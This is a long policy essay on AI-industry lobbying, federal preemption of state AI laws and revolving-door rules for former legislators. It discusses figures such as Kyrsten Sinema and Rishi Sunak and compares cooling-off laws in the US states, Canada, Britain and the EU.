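Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona left the Senate in January 2025, and the law bars her from lobbying Congress until January 2027. She works in the government relations practice of the law firm Hogan Lovells, according to the firm's *Senator Kyrsten Sinema*. Bloomberg Government's *Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema Joins Hogan Lovells DC Office* reports that a leader at the firm cited her experience in AI and cryptocurrency. She also co-chairs the AI Infrastructure Coalition with Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana. Its members include Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. As of February 2026, the coalition had not appeared in any lobbying disclosure.

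In autumn 2025 Sinema urged officials in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, to approve an AI data centre. She told them that the city could still decide how companies built such centres, but that "when federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege". She also said that her coalition was working closely with the Trump administration, according to The Advocate. O.D. Harris, a city council member, objected to outsiders interfering in a local decision. On 11 December the council rejected the project unanimously.

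Whether this was lobbying depends on the definition. Phoenix New Times' *Kyrsten Sinema is getting paid to push for a Chandler data center* calls her a paid lobbyist who has not registered as one. Arizona Daily Independent's *Emails Reveal Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema As Lobbyist, Contrary To Claims* makes the same accusation, citing emails about the project. When she joined Hogan Lovells, Sinema told reporters that she was not registering as a lobbyist. The federal bar covers lobbying of Congress, so a former senator can still appeal to a city council on an industry's behalf while the bar is in effect, as Sinema did.

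### Former members who want stricter rules

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead Public First, the campaign network that Anthropic backs. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards. Supporters of stricter rules have therefore hired former members of Congress too, though part of their money comes from Anthropic, which sells AI models and competes with other companies that the rules would cover.

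Because of their timing, these careers provide limited evidence about conduct in office. Carson left the House in 2005 and Goodlatte in 2019, years before AI companies were hiring lobbyists in large numbers. Burr left office about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of the three is likely to have adjusted his votes to please AI employers. Sinema and Graves, however, served until January 2025, when the industry was already recruiting. A study of final-term conduct on AI would have to start with members who left then or later.

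### Former ministers in Britain

British politicians have more often joined AI companies as employees or advisers. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2018 and ran its global policy work until early 2025. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, joined OpenAI in December 2025, more than nine years after leaving office, to run its programme of partnerships with governments.

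As prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, in November 2023, and set up an institute to test AI companies' models. In October 2025, while still a member of Parliament, he became a senior adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that advised former ministers on new jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said he would not advise on British policy and would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

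An outsider cannot tell from this whether the prospect of such a job influenced Sunak. The institute burdened the companies by testing their products, but the testing was voluntary, and a stricter government could have made it compulsory. Sunak could have supported testing and preferred to keep it voluntary without any thought of a job, and companies that like voluntary testing would still want to hire him.

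### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

States have passed AI laws faster than Congress has. Developers rarely build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in a large state can affect a product everywhere. AI companies and their investors have asked Congress for a single national standard that overrides state laws. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes the proposed standard as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025.

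In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and 17 Republican governors later did too. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a milder version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and then turned against it. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they would lose, so the margin exaggerates the opposition.

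Later that year Republican leaders, with President Trump's support, tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill but gave up. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with what the order calls a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz, had met Trump at the White House with technology executives the day before. The timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the order, because a draft had leaked about three weeks earlier.

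A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and there is no general federal AI law. Trump therefore also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He told them to preserve some state powers, including those over children's safety and most of those over data centres. His proposal was therefore narrower on data centres than the preemption Sinema had described in Chandler.

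The administration published its framework for a preemption bill in March 2026. Lobbyists who had spent a year lobbying the White House then turned to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs working towards the same goal in the elections. By the November election, Congress had still not passed a preemption law.

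The White House chose a voluntary programme for the most advanced models. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. One of its vice-chairs is Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders help to fund Leading the Future. Another is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic the same month, demanding documents about recent security incidents.

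The election makes preemption harder to pass, but perhaps not impossible. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. A law that only overrides the states would need Democratic votes it is unlikely to get, and a strict safety law that leaves state rules in place would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The obvious bargain is a national safety standard in return for some preemption, but it would be difficult to agree on how strict the standard should be. Mehlman predicted in June that AI would be one of the two best subjects for bipartisan laws in a divided Washington, though he lobbies for many AI clients, which gives him a reason to think so. Until 3 January, the outgoing Republican majority could also try again to attach preemption to a bill that Congress has to pass.

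### Whether AI policy is captured

In a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academics, for example through research funding. The experts worried most about capture that would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

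These numbers show what a small group of informed people were thinking about, but not how often agenda-setting happens or whether it changed any rule. Experts who study industry influence may also be quicker than others to see it. The interviews predate the AI super PACs and the fight over preemption. They are most useful as a list of places to look, most of which, such as research funding, are outside the lobbying records.

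Tanglis and O'Grady go further, claiming that the surge of AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation". The growth in lobbying and the lack of a federal law did happen at the same time. But companies hire lobbyists when they expect Congress to act, so a rise in the number of bills would increase lobbying even if the lobbyists achieved nothing. Some of the lobbyists also wanted federal regulation. And Congress left much technology unregulated long before the surge, partly because of its leaders' priorities and its own lack of expertise.

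Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a repeated shift away from the public interest, caused by the industry's own intent and action. Intent is easy to establish in the case of preemption. Campaign Legal Center calls the industry's election spending an open effort to elect people who will support its policies, and the super PACs do not deny it. Whether preemption would serve the public interest is disputed. Supporters argue that small companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules, and opponents argue that a weak national law would leave people with no protection. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is right depends on what the national law would contain.

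The test for capture fails most clearly on whether policy has shifted. Congress refused to pass preemption twice in 2025 and had not passed it by the 2026 election, so despite its efforts, the industry has not captured Congress on this issue.

The executive branch is a better candidate for regulatory capture. It has repeatedly chosen voluntary measures, and former investors hold senior posts in it. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' donations after the 2024 election clearly won them favorable policies. But in July 2024, before those donations, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump about a week after the party adopted the platform. They may have backed him because he already agreed with them, in which case the money helped a friendly politician more than it changed his mind. An investigator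 would need drafts of Trump's order and the framework, with a record of who asked for which changes, to show that the industry changed what he would have done anyway.

Anthropic's experience also fits badly with the idea that money buys policy. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $490,000 on outside lobbyists, against OpenAI's $330,000, and one of the firms it had hired, Ballard Partners, has close ties to Trump. The administration nevertheless moved to label the company a national security threat, and later barred it from giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, as Oprysko reports. Anthropic probably hired more lobbyists because it was in trouble. A researcher who compared companies' lobbying with how the government treated them might therefore conclude that lobbying leads to worse treatment, which would be as misleading as the opposite conclusion.

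### Strict rules that might protect large companies

Some critics think the danger of capture lies in the safety rules themselves, which could limit new competitors in the way Stigler described. Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to pay for outside tests that cost $10 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of that on the tests. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half, and might give up or sell itself to the larger company.

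In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California safety law that exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Such an exemption removes most of the objection about costs, since a start-up with $20 million in revenue would not have to pay for the tests. It is less help to a company that is growing towards the threshold, or to one that gives its models away and would be liable if someone misused them.

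If strict rules mainly protected the leading AI developers from competition, most of them should want such rules. Instead, OpenAI's president and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, fund the campaign for light regulation. Anthropic is the one leading developer whose position fits the entrenchment theory, but its position also fits a sincere belief that the technology is dangerous, and Anthropic would have to follow the rules too. The worry about entrenchment is a good reason to look closely at the details of a licensing scheme or a testing requirement, particularly who has to comply and who runs the tests. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, because the companies with the most money to lose are mostly arguing for that already.

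### When the industry loses

The defence bill of late 2025 allows a rough comparison. AI companies wanted Congress to add preemption, and it did not. Nvidia wanted Congress to drop proposed limits on selling AI chips to China, and it did. Trump sided with the industry both times, so his support does not explain the difference. One explanation is that preemption had alarmed governors, attorneys general and parents, while few voters follow export rules for chips. Another is that Nvidia only needed to keep something out of the bill, which is easier in Congress than getting something in.

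Chandler fits both explanations. The developer needed the council's approval, and residents who would have lived near the data centre had a strong reason to attend council meetings. A Gallup poll in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, and voters rejected them in almost every local and state ballot measure on the subject that November. Money and a former senator's advice help an industry less when the officials making the decision can already hear from their constituents about it.

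Public opposition has so far been better at blocking measures that AI companies want than at passing ones the companies oppose. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027, about half of which are meant to reduce harm. Supporters of the harm-reducing bills need the committee time, the floor votes and the 60 senators that the backers of preemption could not get.

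## Rules on lobbying after office and what they achieve

A member of Congress who leaves office in January 2027 can start work for an AI company the next day. Federal law limits what she may do there for one year if she sat in the House and two if she sat in the Senate. Most American states have similar rules for their legislators, while Canada's rules are much stricter and the European Parliament's are looser. Researchers have measured how the state rules affect lobbying, but they know far less about whether such rules improve policy.

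### What former members may not do

Under the federal criminal code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, a former member of Congress may not contact anyone who works there to influence an official decision on another person's behalf. The ban also covers staff of other legislative offices, such as the GAO.

The House Committee on Ethics' *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment* (2024) uses examples to show how strict the rule is. A former member who phones an old colleague to ask her to meet a client breaks the law, even if he does not attend the meeting. So does one who urges a colleague to fund a friend's charity, even if he is not paid to do so. If a sitting member asks a former member what his client thinks of a bill, he may not answer, though he may refer her to another lobbyist at his firm.

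He may do almost anything for an American client behind the scenes, including planning a campaign, choosing whom to approach and telling other lobbyists what to say, as long as nobody mentions his name. The committee reasons that officials who don't know about his part can't be swayed by it. That is true of the influence of friendship, but clients also pay former insiders for what they know about particular legislators, and a colleague can use that knowledge just as well. Former senator Jon Kyl told the Washington Post that there was "a huge amount of work that can be done" during his two-year wait.

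Former members may also lobby the White House and federal agencies as soon as they leave office, unless they represent a foreign government. This is a large gap for AI, because the executive branch has made most of the recent federal decisions about it. The ban doesn't cover lobbying state or local officials either, which is why Sinema could address a city council. Former members may attend fundraisers for their old colleagues and donate to them, provided they don't use the occasion to lobby.

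The rule on foreign governments is broader. For a year, a former member may not even advise a foreign government on how to influence American officials. Congress could therefore have banned behind-the-scenes advice to American companies too, and it considered something close to this in 2007. According to Public Citizen, senators Russ Feingold and Barack Obama proposed longer and wider restrictions. The Senate doubled its waiting period to two years but refused to extend the restrictions beyond direct contacts, and the House kept its one-year period.

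The one-year ban on well-paid staff is much narrower for House aides. A former aide to a House member is barred from lobbying only that member and her office, and may lobby the other 434 offices immediately.

### Looking for a job while still in office

Members may negotiate with future employers before they leave. A House member must tell the Ethics Committee within three business days of starting negotiations, which do not include exploratory conversations. The committee keeps the notice confidential unless the member has a conflict of interest and withdraws from official matters that affect the employer.

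Few of these notices have become public. After the Congress that ended in January 2019, Bloomberg Government's *Want to Find Out Whether a Lawmaker is Job Hunting?* found that senators had filed nine public disclosures in total, only one of them from a senator who had just left. Nine former House members had also filed publicly.

The House rules mainly guard against favours to one employer. The Ethics Committee strongly encourages members to abstain from voting on a bill that singles out a company they are negotiating with. But by long custom members may vote on matters that affect them only as part of a large class, and nobody can force them to abstain. A member negotiating with an AI developer could probably vote on a bill covering the whole industry. Egerod found that departing senators moved towards the industry that later hired them, but not towards the particular company, so the rules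 do least to prevent the behaviour for which he found the most evidence.

### Who has to register

A separate law, with a different test, governs who must register as a lobbyist. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Preparing for contacts counts towards the 20%. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and a company with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying.

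A former senator working for a data centre company has to register as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her time for the company in a quarter on lobbying. Suppose she works 200 hours in a quarter. If she spends 38 of them phoning senators and preparing for the calls, she is at 19% and need not register. She also need not register if she spends 150 hours planning the company's campaign but makes only one call herself.

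The two laws therefore apply to different people. A politician who makes one phone call in her first year out of office could be committing a crime without being a lobbyist. Someone who directs a lobbying campaign full time but never contacts an official may comply with both laws and appear in no public record.

### How often anyone is punished

A former member who breaks the cooling-off law risks up to a year in prison, or up to five if the breach was wilful. He also risks a fine of up to $122,480 or the amount he earned from the breach, whichever is greater. The Justice Department rarely brings these cases. The Ethics Committee gives three examples, none of them a former member who had lobbied Congress too soon: the lobbyist Jack Abramoff; the congressman Bob Ney, who pleaded guilty in 2006 to conspiring to break the rules; and Doug Hampton, a former Senate aide who received a year's probation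 in 2012.

There may be few cases partly because few people break the law, which allows so much that it is easy to obey. But breaches are also hard to detect, since usually only the two people on a phone call know what was said. Outside groups have reported suspicious cases. Jeff Miller, a former Republican congressman from Florida, registered as an agent for Qatar seven months after leaving the House. Campaign Legal Center's *Former Congressman May Have Violated Revolving Door Ban as a Foreign Lobbyist* argues that he broke the law if he did the work he described in his registration. The group's *Complaint to the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia* asks prosecutors to investigate whether Alexander Mooney, a former Republican congressman from West Virginia, lobbied Congress during his first year out of office without registering. These are allegations and do not show that either man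 broke the law.

Officials enforce the registration law mostly against people who have already registered. When registrants miss a report, the clerk of the House and the secretary of the Senate refer them to federal prosecutors in Washington. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), prosecutors had received 12,391 such referrals for 2016 to 2025, and about 46% of the lobbyists referred had since filed. Many of the others no longer worked for the firm concerned. Prosecutors reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. One full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals do this work, although officials told GAO that they had enough resources.

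None of this identifies people who never registered, and the GAO's annual audit does not have to look for them. The Nation's *After ‘Nation’ Investigation, DOJ May Investigate Shadow Lobbyists* reported that the Justice Department had never brought a case against anyone for failing to register. The department brought such a case in 2020 against Abramoff, who had returned to lobbying after prison. Congress had tightened the law in 2007 partly because of his earlier crimes.

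The register is also incomplete for the lobbyists it lists. They have to disclose earlier jobs in Congress and senior government posts, but the GAO estimated from a sample of 101 reports that about 22% of all reports may have left out some of these jobs, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. Researchers who relied only on these disclosures would therefore undercount former officials.

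### Rules in the states and abroad

Fisman and colleagues count 40 states with cooling-off laws as of December 2025. Hermani (2026), in *Michigan poised to close ‘revolving door’ for lawmaker lobbyists*, cites a count of at least 38 from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The counts differ partly because the definition of a ban varies. Hermani lists a six-month ban in Illinois, where Fisman and colleagues find no law.

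The table compares the length of the main rules. They also differ in which contacts they forbid.

| Former office | Wait | What the person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| US House member | 1 year | Contact Congress for someone else |
| US senator | 2 years | Contact Congress for someone else |
| State legislator, most states with a law | 1 year | Lobby, with details that vary by state |
| Florida legislator | 6 years | Lobby the state government for pay |
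| Canadian MP, senator or minister | 5 years | Lobby the federal government for pay, with exceptions |
| Member of the European Parliament | 6 months | Lobby the Parliament |
| European commissioner | 2 years (3 for the president) | Lobby the Commission on subjects they handled |
| British minister | 2 years | Lobby the government |
| British MP who was not a minister | 6 months | Lobby ministers, MPs or officials for pay |

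Michigan may soon join the states with a real ban. Its existing law applies only to legislators who resign before their term ends. In July 2026 the legislature sent Governor Gretchen Whitmer bills that would make all departing legislators wait two years before lobbying. Matt Hall, the Republican House speaker, promoted the bills as a way to end the practice. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, told Hermani that it was much more questionable whether such rules deal with corruption.

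North Dakota voters approved a two-year lobbying ban in 2018 that is broader than most. According to Public News Service (2019), it covers any kind of lobbying work. If officials apply it as described, a former legislator there could not do what Kyl did.

Canada's ban is the longest of any national legislature in the table, but it has exceptions. A former MP may work for a company that lobbies if lobbying is not a significant part of her own job, and the lobbying commissioner can exempt people. Advising a client on strategy is generally legal too.

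Until October 2025, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers, including Sunak, on whether and how they could take new jobs, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government then closed it and gave former ministers' cases to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, and senior officials' cases to the Civil Service Commission. A minister who seriously breaks the rules may now have to give up severance pay, which is a modest penalty for someone whose new job pays several times a minister's salary.

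### What bans do to lobbying

The best measurements come from the American states. Before the cooling-off laws, 6.1% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year and 9.4% within two years. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the laws cut the one-year rate by 3.9 percentage points (64%) and the two-year rate by 5.4 points (57%).

The share of former legislators registering as lobbyists in the second year fell from 3.3% to about 1.8%. About four in five of these bans last only one year, so the share should have risen if legislators had simply waited for the ban to end. Some of the fall must come from states with longer bans. The rest suggests that people who can't lobby immediately find other work and stay in it, or that firms lose interest in them, although the difference between two estimates is less certain than either one.

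Strickland (2020) supports the second explanation. According to Fisman and colleagues' summary of his work, interest groups hire fewer former legislators as lobbyists where cooling-off periods are longer. Strickland also found that lobbyists' connections lose value as new legislators arrive, so a former legislator who has to wait two years has fewer useful contacts to offer an employer.

All these figures depend on lobbyists' registrations, so a former legislator who advises clients during the waiting period and afterwards, without registering, counts as a success for the law. Most of the unregistered former members of Congress whom Draca identified had joined lobbying firms after the 2007 law tightened the rules. The state laws may therefore have reduced influence by less than 64 per cent. Nobody has yet repeated the work on shadow lobbyists for the states.

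### What bans do to policy

Fisman and colleagues cite two studies of policy itself, and the results differ. Brancaccio and Kang (2025) studied municipal bonds, which cities and other local governments sell to borrow money. Underwriters, the banks that buy these bonds and resell them to investors, can profit from complicated terms, which make a bond harder to value and trade. After some states restricted the jobs that officials involved in issuing bonds could take later, the bonds became simpler. This is what we would expect if some officials had been accepting complicated terms to please future employers.

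Law and Long (2012) studied similar rules for electricity regulators and found little effect on prices. One possible reason for the difference is that a few officials can settle the terms of a bond, while a commission sets electricity prices in formal proceedings that consumer groups can join. That would fit the evidence that patent examiners, who decide alone, favour firms that might hire them.

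Neither study concerns technology, and both are about agency officials rather than legislators. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission did more enforcement work once a cooling-off rule applied to them, which is the closest evidence on conduct in a federal agency. For legislators, there is good evidence that bans reduce registered lobbying, but none that they improve oversight.

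### The price of a ban

Cooling-off laws also deter some people from running for office, moderates more than others. Fisman and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of this effect with the reduction in lobbying. In 1,000 state legislative races, about 270 seats pass to someone new. If 5.4% of the departing legislators would have registered as lobbyists within two years without the law, it prevents about 15 early moves into lobbying. The same law reduces the number of new candidates by 80 to 140, which is between five and ten for each early move it prevents.

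The comparison probably makes the laws look worse than they are. Many of the deterred candidates would have lost, and a single former committee chair who lobbies may affect dozens of bills. Fisman and colleagues do not calculate the net effect, but they think the evidence on balance suggests that lobbying by former officials harms the public.

The case for a ban also depends on how future jobs cause harm. If clients mainly buy contacts, even a short ban helps, because contacts lose value over time. If legislators change their votes to attract employers, a short ban does much less. Suppose a legislator expects to lobby for ten years and earn $125,000 a year more than she would elsewhere. A one-year ban removes a tenth of that reward, leaving most of her reason to please employers. A six-year ban removes 60%, and probably more, since few of her old colleagues would still be in office by then.

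I think a ban of about two years that also covers paid advice would be better than a much longer ban on contacts alone. It would close the easiest way around the law and should do fairly little damage to the pool of candidates.

### Higher pay, public funding and more staff

Another remedy, which acts earlier in a political career, is to raise legislators' pay. This would make office affordable for more people and give members less reason to leave. Members of Congress have earned $174,000 a year since 2009 because they keep blocking the automatic increases that the law provides. Raising the salaries of all 535 members to $250,000 would be cheap, adding about $41 million a year, but the new salary would still be less than the $340,000 a year that the average former member brought in for lobbying firms two decades ago.

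Based on the evidence described earlier, higher pay seems to attract moderates, which would offset one cost of a cooling-off law. But it does not seem to attract working-class candidates, and it may lead members to spend more time raising money.

Public campaign funding would make legislators less dependent on donors and probably give them more time to make laws, as Kistner found in the states. If Weschle is right about campaign money, public funding might also make lobbying jobs more tempting. H.R. 1, a broad election and ethics bill, would have matched small donations to candidates with public money. The House passed versions in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. Democrats could try again in 2027, but they would need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign the bill.

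Hiring more committee staff would affect oversight most directly. House committees had 777 fewer staff in 2023 than in 1994. Restoring those positions at the median congressional salary would cost about $58 million a year before benefits, less than half of the client payments to lobbying firms reported in AI-related filings for 2025. The drop in expert witnesses after Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that more staff would improve hearings.

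### Wider disclosure

Disclosure rules can show the public who is working for whom, but they can't remove the attraction of lobbying pay. The main proposal is to count paid advice as lobbying. According to Public Citizen, H.R. 1 would have done this for former members of Congress, so the existing waiting periods would also have covered strategic consulting.

Another option is to lower the American threshold, which exempts a company from registering if each employee who contacts officials spends less than 20% of their time lobbying. In January 2026 Canada's lobbying commissioner cut the time that a company's employees can collectively spend on lobbying before it has to register, from 32 hours in four weeks to eight hours.

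Neither change would make secret phone calls easier to find. A simpler rule would require former members to publish their employers and clients for several years, whatever work they do, since an employer is much easier to check than a conversation. Law firms would probably object that this breaches confidentiality. Kyl, whose clients included Facebook, returned to the Senate for four months in 2018 and then rejoined his law firm. He refused to name nine clients on his disclosure form, citing confidentiality rules, though ethics experts disputed that the rules applied.

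### Lifetime bans

Lifetime bans are the most popular proposal among politicians of both parties, but none has passed Congress. In 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, agreed on Twitter that former members should never become lobbyists. Two pairs of senators proposed lifetime bans around the same time, and Jon Tester, a Democrat from Montana, proposed a five-year one.

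The latest bill, the Banning Lobbying and Safeguarding Trust (BLAST) Act, would bar members of Congress from lobbying Congress after they leave office. Barry Moore, a Republican from Alabama, introduced it in the House in June 2026 (Yaffee, 2026, *Barry Moore introduces BLAST Act to ban members of Congress from lobbying*). Its first cosponsors were Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democrat from Washington state (Rossmann, 2026, *Crane Offers Support for Barring Members of Congress from Lobbying*). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

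Nobody can yet measure what a lifetime lobbying ban would do. The nearest example is Florida's six-year ban, but it took effect only at the end of 2022, so the first legislators it covers still cannot lobby. Fisman and colleagues' model gives some idea of whom a lifetime ban would deter from office. Among people who value a term in office at $100,000, the one-period ban in the earlier example deterred those earning between $175,000 and $200,000 in private work. A lifetime ban would deter those earning between $100,000 and $200,000, a range four times as wide.

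A permanent ban that covers only contacts would also push more former members into unregistered advice, because they could never lobby openly. Courts might strike it down too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Missouri's two-year ban violated the free speech rights of Rocky Miller, a former state representative who wanted to lobby, and of a firm that wanted to hire him. The ruling covers their case and does not bind courts in most of the country, but a lifetime ban would be harder to defend than a two-year one.
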